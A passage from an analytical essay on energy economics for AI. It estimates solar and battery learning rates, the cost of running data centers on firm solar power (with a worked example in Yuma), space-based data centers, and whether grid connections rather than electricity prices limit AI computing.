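The rates for whole solar plants are harder to interpret. Dardour and colleagues estimate 34% for the world, 22% for China, 29% for the United States and 49% for Europe. Europe's rate is probably high because it imports panels that got cheaper through production for other markets, while the formula spreads the whole fall over Europe's own, fewer doublings, and not because European builders learn more than twice as fast as Chinese ones. The worldwide rate has a similar problem, because part of the fall in average cost came from building a growing share of plants in China, where they are cheap.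 The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar in 2010 and 2,392 in 2025, almost six doublings. An 88% fall in cost over six doublings is about 30% per doubling, slightly below the 34% estimate.

Economists also point out that building more solar makes it cheaper, and that people build more of it because it gets cheaper. A learning rate estimated from past data may therefore overstate how much building more solar would lower its price.

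### How many doublings a tenfold fall takes

If each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by a fraction L, called the learning rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes log 10 / −log(1 − L) doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, that is 10.3 doublings, so cumulative output has to grow to about 1,280 times today's. At 30%, it is 6.5 doublings, or about 88 times today's.

The world added 511 gigawatts of solar in 2025. Here is how far costs would fall by 2040 if yearly additions stayed at that level or grew steadily, ignoring old plants that close:

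| Yearly additions | Total by 2040 | Doublings from 2025 | Cost at a 20% learning rate | Cost at a 30% learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 511 GW | 10,100 GW | 2.1 | 1.6 times cheaper | 2.1 times cheaper |
| Grow 10% a year | 20,300 GW | 3.1 | 2.0 times cheaper | 3.0 times cheaper |
| Grow 20% a year | 46,600 GW | 4.3 | 2.6 times cheaper | 4.6 times cheaper |

The 46,600 gigawatts of panels in the last row would generate about twice as much electricity as the whole world does now, assuming the average capacity factor of plants built in 2025. For capacity to grow 88-fold by 2040, annual additions would have to rise 37% every year, and the panels would then generate about ten times as much electricity as the world does now. The industry would run out of customers if it kept growing that fast for long.

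The solar price declines of the 2010s are hard to repeat, mainly because cumulative capacity is now so much larger. It doubled almost six times in 15 years because it started so low. Each doubling now requires building as much capacity as the world has built in its entire history.

By the same arithmetic, demand from AI could make panels cheaper, as Kokotajlo argued, but only slightly. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center would need roughly 5 gigawatts of average panels to generate the electricity it uses in a year. A hundred such data centers would add about 490 gigawatts, or just over a quarter of a doubling. That would make solar 6% cheaper at a learning rate of 20%, and 9% cheaper at 30%.

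Batteries with a 20% learning rate need the same 1,280-fold growth for a tenfold fall in cost, but they are at an earlier stage. Dardour and colleagues report that the world installed 307 gigawatt-hours of battery storage in 2025, up 67% from the year before and up from 2 gigawatt-hours in 2015. Storage uses much the same cells as electric cars, so each doubling in production for cars also makes storage cheaper.

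### Forecasts and their record

Forecasters have a poor record on solar, and until about 2021 nearly all their wrong forecasts were too pessimistic. In a 2014 roadmap, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that average solar costs would fall 25% by 2020 and 65% by 2050. By IRENA's figures, the levelized cost fell 66% between 2014 and 2020, about as much as the IEA had projected by 2050.

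In a 2022 paper in the journal *Joule*, Rupert Way and colleagues reviewed nearly 3,000 projections for the 2010s from models that combine the economy, energy use and the climate. On average, the projections had solar costs falling 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Way and colleagues proposed using learning curves instead. Their method treats each year's change in cost as the effect of experience plus a random shock, estimates both from past data and gives probabilities for a range of future costs rather than a single path. They tested it by forecasting the past costs of more than 50 technologies from earlier data.

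Optimistic predictions have been less accurate since 2021. In March of that year, the US Department of Energy set a target of $30 per MWh for large solar plants by 2025 and $20 by 2030. Although it was not a forecast, the target gives an idea of what seemed achievable when Kokotajlo wrote his list. Seel and colleagues estimate that the cost for plants that opened in 2024 was $60 per MWh.

Dardour and colleagues project costs using learning curves, but assume a slower decline than the curves alone would give, because labor, permits and grid connections don't get cheaper as predictably as panels do. They project that the cost of the average plant will fall from $667 per kilowatt in 2025 to $407 in 2030 and $351 in 2035, with most of the fall in the first five years. If costs kept falling after 2035 at the pace projected for 2030–2035, a plant would cost about $300 per kilowatt in 2040, a 2.2-fold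 fall from 2025. For the United States, they project a fall from $1,180 to $483 by 2035, which would more than reverse the recent increases.

The Annual Technology Baseline, from an American national laboratory, sets out conservative, moderate and advanced cases for each energy source. Even its advanced case also stops well short of a tenfold fall in cost. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie is more cautious still. According to PV Tech's *Solar PV retains most competitive LCOE globally in 2025*, the firm expects the levelized cost of solar on European business premises to fall 49% by 2060. It expects the cost of electricity from four-hour batteries in Europe to drop below $100 per MWh by 2026 and then by another 35% by 2060.

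Past forecasts were too pessimistic about solar, and these may be too. The gap between the forecast fall of 2.6% a year and the actual 15% grows to a factor of almost four over a decade. For solar plants to become ten times cheaper by 2040, the IRENA path would have to be wrong by a factor of about 4.5 over 15 years, which is roughly the same size of error. But the earlier error occurred while solar capacity was doubling about four times in ten years, and even if annual additions grow 20% a year, the next four doublings will take until about 2039. Two flat years are weak evidence by themselves, since the price of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, more than tripled between 2020 and 2022 and then fell by almost 90%. I think solar plants will most likely become two to three times cheaper by 2040. Five times is possible, but ten would need something outside the trend, such as a new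 kind of cell that is also much cheaper to install.

### Metals and land

The evidence so far goes against jacopo's prediction that metals would become scarce, but it supports the prediction that they would make up a growing share of the cost.

Lithium's price at the start of 2026 was more than twice what it had been a year earlier, but still about 70% below its 2022 peak, according to the IEA. Demand for storage had grown faster than expected, and a large Chinese mine had suspended work. S&P Global still forecast that supply would exceed demand by 109,000 tonnes in 2026, down from 141,000 in 2025. Battery makers have also found ways to avoid some metals. LFP cells contain no nickel or cobalt, and Dardour and colleagues report that LFP's share of large storage projects grew from 49% in 2021 to 91% in 2025. Sodium-ion batteries need no lithium, but they still had less than 1% of that market.

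The price of lithium would make a tenfold fall in battery prices very difficult. TrendForce's *EV Cells Continue Rising in December 2025* (2026) puts battery-grade lithium carbonate at 103,000 yuan per tonne, or nearly $15 per kilogram. An LFP battery needs roughly 0.6 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, or about $9 worth. A tenfold fall would take the price of a storage pack from $70 to $7 per kilowatt-hour, which is less than the cost of the lithium alone.

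Silver has a similar effect on the cost of solar panels. Higher silver prices helped push the price of solar cells from 4.3 cents per watt in 2025 to 5.8 cents in early 2026. That increase of $15 per kilowatt is about 2% of the cost of an average solar plant today, but it would be over a fifth of the cost of a plant ten times cheaper. Manufacturers can use less silver or replace it with copper, and current silver prices give them good reason to.

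Land has been less of a problem than jacopo expected. India and China, two of the four places where jacopo thought it was too scarce, now have some of the cheapest solar power in the world. A large solar plant takes up about two hectares (five acres) per megawatt, so the 46,600 gigawatts in the fastest of the three growth paths would cover about 0.6% of the world's land, an area about the size of Nigeria. At a 20% learning rate, a tenfold fall requires 1,280-fold growth, which would cover about 40% of the world's land at today's efficiency.

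Land rent could still matter if solar power became very cheap. At $1,000 an acre per year, land for the $43-per-MWh plant would cost about $1.90 per MWh. That is only about 4% of $43, but it would be almost half of the price if it fell tenfold to $4.30. In a desert where land rents for $50 an acre per year, the land would cost about 10 cents per MWh, so Kokotajlo's answer to jacopo was a good one, at least about land.

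## Running a data center on solar power day and night

The $43 per MWh in the last example buys electricity only while the sun shines. A data center runs around the clock, so a solar-powered one also needs batteries for the night, extra panels for the winter and some other source for cloudy weeks. Firm power is electricity that is available at every hour, whatever the weather. At American prices, making solar power firm roughly triples its cost.

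### A worked example in Yuma

In *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, Vernon used a solar modeling program and a typical year of weather to estimate what a 100-megawatt data center would need in Yuma, Arizona, one of the sunniest cities in the United States. A data center of that size uses 2,400 MWh a day.

At a capacity factor of 30%, a megawatt of panels generates 7.2 MWh on an average day, so 333 megawatts would generate as much electricity over the year as the data center uses. But on the gloomiest day in Vernon's data, a megawatt of panels in Yuma generates only about 1.35 MWh, so the data center would need 1,773 megawatts of panels to get through that day on sunlight alone.

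The batteries have to last through a winter night and the dim hours on either side. Vernon allows for 18 hours, or 1,800 MWh. Batteries are so expensive that there is no reserve for a second dark day, and the panels must refill them every day.

Most data centers already have diesel generators in case the grid fails. If these supply about 1% of the year's electricity, the panels no longer have to meet all of the demand on the worst days. The array only needs to be large enough for a day when each megawatt of panels generates about 4.6 MWh, which requires 526 megawatts.

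The table shows the cost of both designs, using figures from the previous section: $1,180 per kilowatt for panels, $270 per kilowatt-hour for batteries and a discount rate of 7.7%. Generators cost $800 per kilowatt, and their fuel costs about $250 per MWh. Panels last 35 years and everything else lasts 20.

| | With diesel generators | Without generators |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 526 MW | 1,773 MW |
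| Batteries | 1,800 MWh | 1,800 MWh |
| Purchase price | $1.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Cost of panels, per MWh used | $64 | $215 |
| Cost of batteries, per MWh used | $55 | $55 |
| Cost of generators and fuel, per MWh used | $12 | None |
| Total, per MWh used | $131 | $270 |

These figures are rough. Vernon's model leaves out the electricity lost in charging and discharging batteries, which would require about 7% more panels to replace, and a longer weather record would contain worse days. The 1% share for generators is also approximate, but raising it to 3% would add only about $5 per MWh in fuel.

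At $131 per megawatt-hour, power costs about 57% more than the $83.40 that Epoch AI assumes for an ordinary American site. The higher price would raise the total cost of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center by about 4%.

Much of the $131 comes from the American prices of panels and batteries. At Chinese prices and with the same financing, electricity from the Yuma system would cost about $58 per MWh. If panels and batteries became ten times cheaper than they are in the United States now, the cost would fall only to about $28, because upkeep, generators and fuel would cost as much as before. That is a 4.7-fold fall for a site already running on solar power, but only a threefold fall from Epoch AI's price. Making panels and batteries ten times cheaper would therefore not be enough to cut the delivered price of electricity tenfold, at least for a site like this one.

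### Why the last few percent cost so much

The more often a battery is used, the less each kilowatt-hour it delivers costs. At a price of $270 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, a battery costs about $27 a year for each kilowatt-hour it can store. If the data center drains it every night, each kilowatt-hour delivered costs about 7 cents. A second battery, kept for long cloudy spells, has the same annual cost but is drained only five times a year, so each kilowatt-hour it delivers costs $5.40.

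Extra panels have the same problem. The 1,247 megawatts of panels that replace the diesel generators in Yuma cost about $132 million a year but are needed for only 8,760 MWh, or roughly $15,000 per MWh. On most other days, their output isn't needed. The larger array could generate more than five times as much electricity as the data center uses, and without a grid connection, the owner can't sell the surplus.

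How many panels a data center needs depends more on clouds than on the average amount of sunshine. El Paso is also sunny, and a data center there with generators needs 606 megawatts of panels, only 15% more than one in Yuma. Without generators, it needs 3,017 megawatts, and one in San Antonio needs 4,216.

The cost of solar power climbs well before the last 1% of demand. *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), by the energy think tank Ember, models a constant demand of 1 gigawatt in Las Vegas. With 6 gigawatts of panels and 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries, solar power meets 97% of that demand at $104 per MWh. The battery is that large because winter nights in the middle latitudes last about 15 hours, according to Carbon Brief. Meeting only 60% of the demand would cost $65 per MWh, according to Volts, so each additional MWh between 60% and 97% costs about $167. Ember considers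 meeting the remaining 3% with solar power likely to be uneconomical.

In northern Europe, winter is a bigger obstacle than night. Researchers at LUT University in Finland modeled a constant one-gigawatt demand supplied by wind, solar power, batteries and a backup plant. pv magazine's *Renewables-powered data centers feasible with sevenfold solar and wind overbuild, study finds* (2026) gives the cost at the best location as about €100 ($115) per MWh for supplying all 8,760 hours of the year and less than €80 ($92) for supplying 8,000. The last 760 hours therefore cost more than €300 ($345) per MWh.

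### What the main studies found

Here are the leading estimates for systems that run mostly on solar power. "Panels" and "storage" are for each megawatt of average demand.

| Location | Panels | Storage | Demand met without fuel | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Dhafra, United Arab Emirates | 5.2 MW | 19 MWh | Sold as firm power | $70 |
| Las Vegas | 6 MW | 17 MWh | 97% | $104 |
| West Texas | 4.3 MW | 14 MWh | Not guaranteed in cloudy spells | $130 |
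| Yuma, with diesel | 5.3 MW | 18 MWh | About 99% | $131 |
| Southern California desert | About 7 MW | About 20 MWh | 99% | About $150 |
| Eastern Colorado | About 9 MW | About 26 MWh | 99% | $185 |

The Al Dhafra estimate comes from *24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), another report for IRENA. They define the firm cost of solar power as the cost of meeting a given share of a constant demand, usually 95%, with panels and batteries. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) puts their range for sunny regions at $54 to $82 per MWh, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal plants in China and more than $100 for new gas plants worldwide.

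Al Dhafra's design is almost the same as Yuma's, but its power costs about half as much. Dardour and colleagues assume that the whole project costs $5.94 billion and that its investors accept a 5% return. At the American prices used for Yuma, the same equipment would cost $11.3 billion, and with a 7.7% return its electricity would cost about $122 per MWh. Prices and financing explain nearly all of the gap, so a data center in Arizona can't get power for $70 per MWh by copying the Emirati design.

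The figures for California and Colorado come from *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, by Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues. They divided the continental United States into 4,378 hexagons and looked for the cheapest way to power the same set of AI chips in each. They compared solar power and batteries with an on-site gas plant and the local grid. The solar designs had to supply 99% of the power needed without generators, even after 25 years of wear, with the batteries replaced once. This strict target explains why the desert site, only about 70 miles from Yuma, needs more panels and storage than Vernon's design. The desert site's batteries are so large that they sit fully charged for more than a quarter of the year.

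Newkirk and colleagues also tested wiring the whole site for direct current, which panels, batteries and chips all use. The grid and most data center wiring use alternating current. Direct-current wiring removes the inverters and some of the conversion losses, and it cuts the cost of solar power by an average of 17%. In Colorado, the cost falls from $223 to $185 per MWh, but industrial customers there paid only $78 for grid power in the study's data. In the cloudiest corner of Washington State, solar power would cost $1,100.

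#### Solar or gas

S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) compares solar power with a combined-cycle gas plant, which also generates electricity from its exhaust heat. For a 627-megawatt data center in West Texas, gas costs $61 per MWh and solar power with batteries costs $130, without tax credits. Newkirk and colleagues find a much smaller difference in Colorado, where gas power costs $163 and solar power $185.

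Most of the disagreement is about the price of gas. West Texas has some of the cheapest gas in the country, while gas for the Colorado plant costs $7.70 per million British thermal units, a measure of the fuel's heat. At Oklahoma's price of $3.01, the Colorado plant's electricity would cost $124. The Colorado plant is also smaller than the one in Texas and includes diesel generators big enough to run the whole site. The Texas plant has no backup, even though S&P Global expects repairs and maintenance to keep such plants offline for up to 9% of the year. If diesel generators at the Yuma prices covered those hours, the Texas plant's electricity would cost about $87.

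The Texas solar estimate is also too low. S&P Global based the number of panels on their average annual output, so the system would run short of power during several cloudy days in a row. With backup added to both designs, gas power is clearly cheaper in West Texas, provided gas prices stay low.

Combining solar power with gas looks better than relying on either alone if the aim is to use less gas. In December 2024, five researchers from Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids published an early and influential study of off-grid solar power for AI, using systems with panels, batteries and gas generators. They explain in North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* that getting 44% of the electricity from solar power cost nearly the same as using gas alone, while getting 90% added $23 per MWh. Replacing the remaining gas would have cost far more.

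pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports that researchers identified sites near gas pipelines in the American Southwest with room for 1,200 gigawatts of off-grid data centers. They expected AI to need between 30 and 300 gigawatts by 2030.

Later work has extended the idea to less sunny places. *Solar and batteries can power the world* (Brown, 2026) estimates that by 2030, solar power and batteries could meet 90% of a constant demand for less than €80 ($92) per MWh in the places where 80% of the world's people live. That price includes fuel to meet the other 10% of demand.

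#### Wind and hydrogen

Wind often blows at night and in winter, so a site with both wind and solar power needs less storage. Sirgo (2025), in *A Techno-Economic Assessment of Hybrid Renewable Energy and Battery Storage Systems*, finds that wind is generally the cheapest renewable source for a data center and that adding solar power lets renewables cover more of its demand. The designs covered between 31% and 98% of demand, and their costs ranged from $27.50 to more than $100 per MWh.

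Even with wind, the Finnish system needs about seven times as much generating capacity as the data center draws. LUT University (2026) puts the system's cost at €103–121 ($118–139) per MWh. The system also needs a backup plant that burns a renewable fuel, such as biogas or hydrogen, and can supply the entire site through long periods of cloud and little wind.

Hydrogen could also store solar energy from summer for use in winter. Surplus solar power splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, the hydrogen is stored in an underground salt cavern, and fuel cells later turn it back into electricity. This process loses more than half the energy, but storing hydrogen in a cavern is very cheap. Hydrogen is therefore a reasonable choice for a few weeks a year but a poor one for nightly use.

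*Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) estimates that adding hydrogen would save a one-gigawatt data center $1.1 billion a year compared with using batteries alone, or about $126 per MWh. The saving is so large mainly because firm power from panels and batteries alone is so expensive. In Yuma, it costs $270 per MWh. If hydrogen saved $126 there, power would still cost about $144, more than with the design that uses a little diesel. Hydrogen would make more sense for a company that refused to burn fossil fuel and could build near a suitable salt formation.

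IRENA expects the cost of firm renewable power to fall by up to 40% by 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA Says 24/7 Renewables Now Cost-Competitive*. A 40% fall would be a large saving, but it would reduce the cost by a factor of only 1.7.

### What companies have built

Al Dhafra will be by far the biggest test of firm solar power, with 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. It will sell its electricity to the grid.

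Data centers that run on their own solar power are much smaller. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes an off-grid system for smaller-scale data centers that the cloud company Crusoe has worked on with Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, and the solar company Erthos. When Redwood announced the system's Nevada site in June 2025, the site had 63 megawatt-hours of storage, made from used electric-car batteries, and supplied about 2,000 AI chips. If those chips draw as much power as the ones Newkirk and colleagues studied, the whole data center needs only about 2 megawatts, 1/500 of what a gigawatt site needs.

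The larger design with 90% solar power and 10% gas has had little testing. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) warns that combining the parts won't be as simple in practice as it is in concept, because the control software will have to solve problems that nobody has met yet.

The largest off-grid projects use gas. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries* reports that GW Ranch, a planned data center in West Texas, will have 7.65 gigawatts of gas generators and 1.8 gigawatts of batteries. xAI is also installing batteries at its Colossus site, to steady the output of the gas turbines there rather than to store solar power for the night. According to Fortune (2026), BloombergNEF has counted 4.9 gigawatts of announced batteries at data centers with their own fossil-fuel plants, about a third of all batteries announced for data center sites.

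### Computing only when the sun shines

Kokotajlo suggested that if storage was a problem, companies could train their models only during the day. This is technically possible because a training run can stop overnight and continue in the morning. It would also eliminate the batteries, the backup generators and most of the extra panels.

If a data center ran only when the sun shone, its chips would stand idle at night, but the owner would still have to pay for them. Suppose running it day and night costs $1, of which 7 cents is electricity. If solar power is free but available for only 30% of the hours, the owner pays 93 cents for 30% of the work. Each hour of work then costs 0.93 / 0.30 = 3.1 times as much as it would if the data center ran day and night.

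An idle hour at Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site wastes about $900,000 in chip and building costs. Running the site for that hour on firm solar power at $131 per MWh would cost about $106,000.

In general, if electricity makes up a share s of the cost of running full-time, and free power is available for a fraction u of the hours, then stopping for the rest of the time pays only if:

(1 − s) / u < 1, or s > 1 − u

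Running the chips for only 30% of the hours would save money only if electricity accounted for more than 70% of the cost. Even if Kokotajlo is right that energy becomes the main cost by 2040, a share of 55% wouldn't be enough. At that share, the chips would have to run for at least 45% of the hours to break even, even if the power were free.

Running a data center only during the day could make financial sense if its chips were very cheap. With new chips, the cost per watt of everything in the data center except electricity would have to fall by a factor of about 31. Old chips are better suited to daytime use because their purchase price no longer matters. An H100 running full-time uses about $1,000 of electricity a year. Running it only on free daytime power would make sense once its other costs, including the rent or resale value its owner gives up by keeping it, fell below about $430 a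 year. An H100 now earns more than $15,000 a year.

If computing is worth what it costs, the operator of Epoch AI's data center should be willing to pay up to about $1,200 per MWh to avoid a shutdown. Burning diesel at $250 per MWh is therefore worthwhile, but shutting down for a few hours a year would cost less than buying extra panels to supply the last 1% of power at $15,000 per MWh. By the same reasoning, an extra battery is worth buying only if it is used on at least 23 nights a year.

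Vernon suggests slowing the chips down on the 10 to 20 worst days instead of buying generators. Generators cost about $800 per kilowatt, while Vernon puts the data center and its servers at $40,000 per kilowatt, so 1% more computing capacity would cost only $400. But servers wear out much sooner than generators. At the prices in Epoch AI's data center hub, the extra capacity costs about $90 per kilowatt a year and generators with their fuel cost about $100, so the two options cost about the same.

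A data center can also reduce its electricity costs by postponing some work. LUT University estimates that if a data center could shift about 10% of its demand at the right times, its electricity would cost 15–24% less. If energy makes up 7% of the total cost, this saves 1–2% of the total. Postponing work is worthwhile if the chips can do it in hours when they would otherwise have been idle, but not if the owner has to buy more chips. *Powering Flexible Data Centers with Off-Grid Renewable Hybrid Power Plants* (van Waveren, 2026) finds a similar benefit from scheduling. A fixed set of wind turbines, solar panels and batteries can reliably supply only a small constant load, but it can deliver more useful energy at a lower cost if some of the work can wait a day or a week.

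### Data centers in orbit

A satellite in a suitable orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, so its solar panels can power chips day and night with hardly any batteries. Google's 2025 paper on Project Suncatcher, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, proposes clusters of satellites that carry Google's AI chips and communicate by laser. A panel in such an orbit could generate up to eight times as much electricity a year as the same panel on the ground.

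Advocates expect this to make AI much cheaper. Starcloud, a startup that put an H100 into orbit in November 2025, predicted that energy in space will cost a tenth as much as on land, even including the launch. In February 2026, Elon Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. But even if Starcloud is right, computing would become only about 6% cheaper, the same saving as if electricity on the ground cost a tenth as much.

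Google's paper gives a more cautious estimate of costs. If launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram, which Google considers possible by the mid-2030s, launching a satellite would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt of power it supplies. At recent prices of around $3,600 per kilogram, it would cost about $14,700. Electricity for Epoch AI's data center on the ground costs about $590 a year per kilowatt of server capacity. So even at the lower launch price, launching the satellite would cost more than the electricity it saves.

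A satellite also replaces the building, the cooling system and the grid connection, which gives it a better chance of competing on cost. On the ground, these and the electricity cost about $2.4 billion a year for a gigawatt of servers. If a satellite lasts as long as its servers, that would pay for about $10,000 of satellite per kilowatt, including the launch. Google's figures imply a weight of about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At $3,600 per kilogram, the launch alone would cost about $72,000 per kilowatt, seven times the budget. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost $4,000, and the panels, the radiators that shed the chips' heat and the rest of the spacecraft would have to cost less than $6,000.

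The aerospace engineer Andrew McCalip has published a calculator that compares the cost of data centers in orbit and on the ground, excluding the chips. In early 2026, its estimate for a one-gigawatt system in orbit was about $42 billion, nearly three times the cost of an equivalent on the ground. If $30 billion of servers were added to each, the orbital system would cost roughly 60% more than the one on the ground.

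Repairs could further favor data centers on the ground, where technicians can replace broken servers. A chip that fails in orbit is probably lost for good. If 3% of the original chips failed each year, a satellite would do about 7.5% less computing over five years, a loss slightly larger than energy's share of the cost of a data center on the ground.

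## Is electricity the binding constraint on AI computing?

Electricity is only about 7% of the cost of running an AI data center, yet the people who build data centers often call it their biggest problem. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, expects the supply of power to limit all future data centers. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters of AI chips if it had enough energy. Altman has told Congress that the supply of energy will limit the supply of AI. All three remarks appear in Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

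### How a small cost can limit output

A car maker that runs out of a $20 part can't finish its cars, even though the part is a tiny share of what a car costs. Cutting the price to $2 wouldn't help if there were still none to buy. The part is then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits output, so that more of any other input would not help. For a data center:

working chips = the smaller of (chips owned) and (power available / power per chip)

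Economists measure how much a company needs more of an input by the input's shadow price, which is how much the company's profit would rise if it had one more unit. If V(P) is the highest profit a company can make with P megawatts of power, the shadow price of power is the slope dV/dP. If the company has more of an input than it can use, that input's shadow price is zero, whatever it cost.

Suppose a company owns enough chips and buildings to use 1,100 megawatts but can get only 1,000. More chips would be worth nothing to it until it got more power. In Epoch AI's cost model, each megawatt of capacity costs $8.5 million a year, including $0.59 million for electricity. The company pays the other $7.9 million whether or not the chips run. If the computing is worth what it costs to provide, one more megawatt would bring in $8.5 million a year and add $0.59 million to the electricity bill. The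 shadow price of a megawatt is therefore $7.9 million a year, about 13 times what the electricity costs.

By the same figures, a finished one-gigawatt site that stands idle wastes $7.9 billion a year, or about $0.66 billion a month. Its electricity would cost $0.59 billion a year, so the owner would lose less by paying double for power for a year than by waiting a month to get it at the normal price.

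xAI made roughly this choice in Memphis. When its data center there opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines instead of waiting for an upgrade. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from a Washington think tank, points out that such generators cost far more to run than a large power plant. CSIS calls the time it takes a site to get electricity its "speed-to-power", and argues that developers care much more about this than about the price.

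An unexpected delay costs a company $0.66 billion a month. A company that expects the delay can postpone buying servers or send them elsewhere, so it wastes only the cost of the empty building, about $0.15 billion a month at the prices in Epoch AI's data center hub. Before a company has bought anything, an extra megawatt is worth only the profit that a complete new site would make. If AI computing sold for 20% more than it cost, that profit would be $1.7 million a year per megawatt, nearly three times the electricity bill. If it sold at cost, the shadow price of power would be zero.

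### What delays the power

Anyone who wants to connect a power plant or a data center to an American grid has to join a queue. The grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand, finds the lines and substations that the newcomer would overload, and quotes a price for upgrading them. If the developer accepts, the operator works out the physical connection and quotes again. The utility starts building only after the developer signs an agreement. According to Works in Progress, the median wait for power plants was 55 months in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005.

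Joining the queue for a grid connection costs very little, and operators take projects in order of arrival, so developers apply early and file many requests, sometimes in several places for the same project. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of projects later in the queue, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now pay for. One wind farm's bill for upgrades rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

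Requests to connect to the grid are a poor guide to future demand. In October 2025, data centers had requested a total of 143.5 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, while the highest demand that grid had ever met was 85.9 gigawatts.

Equipment also takes years to arrive. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives an average wait of two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and about five years for gas turbines. CSIS notes that a gas plant can take as little as a year to build, so most of the delay is the wait for the turbine. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) describes a faster option, small turbines based on jet engines, some of which cost over 50% more than large, efficient ones.

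| What the project needs | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, many countries | As long as 5–10 years | IEA |
| Grid connection for a data center, Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | CSIS |
| Large gas turbine | About 5 years | IEA |
| Small gas turbine, from order to operation | 18–24 months | Epoch AI |
| Transformer | 2–3 years | IEA |

A data center with its own gas plant doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, but it does have to wait for turbines. It also needs more turbines than the grid would need to supply it. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that a reliable on-site plant needs 30–70% more capacity than the data center's demand. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects for American data centers. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing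 land or building at only about a fifth of them. For on-site power of every kind, *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's report, gives 70 gigawatts proposed and 5.6 under construction.

Neighbors and landowners can stop a project. Epoch AI mentions transmission lines that need approval from 1,700 landowners. The IEA cites a count of 20 American data center projects, worth $98 billion, that were delayed or blocked in the second quarter of 2025. Kauf finds that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers (40 miles) of a city of at least 100,000 people, whereas Kokotajlo pictured data centers beside solar farms on empty land.

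### A shortage of connections or of energy?

Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centers, while CSIS finds that the country has effectively no spare capacity. They disagree largely because their claims apply to different hours.

Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, such as summer afternoons when air conditioners are running. At other times, many power plants and lines are barely used. In 2024, 42% of the Texas grid's capacity went unused for half the time. CSIS focuses on the peak hours, using ratings from PJM, the largest American grid operator, that estimate how much of each plant's capacity will be available when it is most needed. Nuclear plants get 95%, gas plants 78%, onshore wind 34% and solar only 13%. American generating capacity has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, but CSIS finds that after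 this adjustment it has stagnated or even shrunk, because wind and solar replaced coal.

Power at peak times and the wires to deliver it are therefore scarce. Cheaper solar panels mostly add to the total kilowatt-hours generated over the year, which are not scarce. At PJM's rating, nearly 8 gigawatts of panels would count as 1 gigawatt at the peak, so even a large fall in their price would do little for a data center waiting for a connection, unless batteries got cheaper as well.

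New rules can ease a shortage of grid connections without any new source of energy. Texas lets a power plant connect before the utility has finished the upgrades if the plant cuts its output when the lines are full. Texas has the fastest connection queue in the country, and Works in Progress attributes much of that speed to this rule. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* finds more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stalled in queues worldwide, including power plants, storage and data centers. It estimates that more flexible connections and better grid technology could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term.

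### The case that power is the limit

CSIS wrote in 2025 that electricity was the binding constraint on American computing. Its strongest evidence is that the big cloud companies couldn't get enough power for the chips they already had. If that is right, another chip would have been worth almost nothing to those companies, and another megawatt of power would have been worth roughly the $7.9 million calculated above.

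The executives' remarks are weaker evidence. Their companies want faster permits and cheaper electricity, so they have reason to stress the problem. Huang also sells chips partly on how much computing they do per watt, which matters most to customers who are short of power.

Forecasts of demand explain why many people expect the shortage to get worse:

| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | Amount |
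|---|---|---|
| IEA, November 2026 | All data centers worldwide | About 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 114 GW on average |
| CSIS, using data from SemiAnalysis | Data centers under development in the United States | Over 80 GW, using over 800 terawatt-hours a year |
| Epoch AI | AI data centers in the United States | 30–80 GW, or 100 GW if growth is very fast |

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a projection that their consumption would double by 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the same IEA outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts. According to Eastmoney, that is roughly Britain's peak demand, and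 planned data centers in some of the main growth markets would need more power than everyone there now uses at the peak.

CSIS's figure of 800 terawatt-hours for the United States alone would be about 80% of what the IEA expects for the whole world. The IEA is more cautious partly because it expects bottlenecks to hold projects back. Earlier in 2026, it kept its central forecast for 2030 close to the previous year's, even though the largest technology companies were planning to spend 75% more than in 2025. This is better evidence of a real limit than the length of any queue, but the bottlenecks the IEA expects include chips as well as power.

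### The case that the limit won't last

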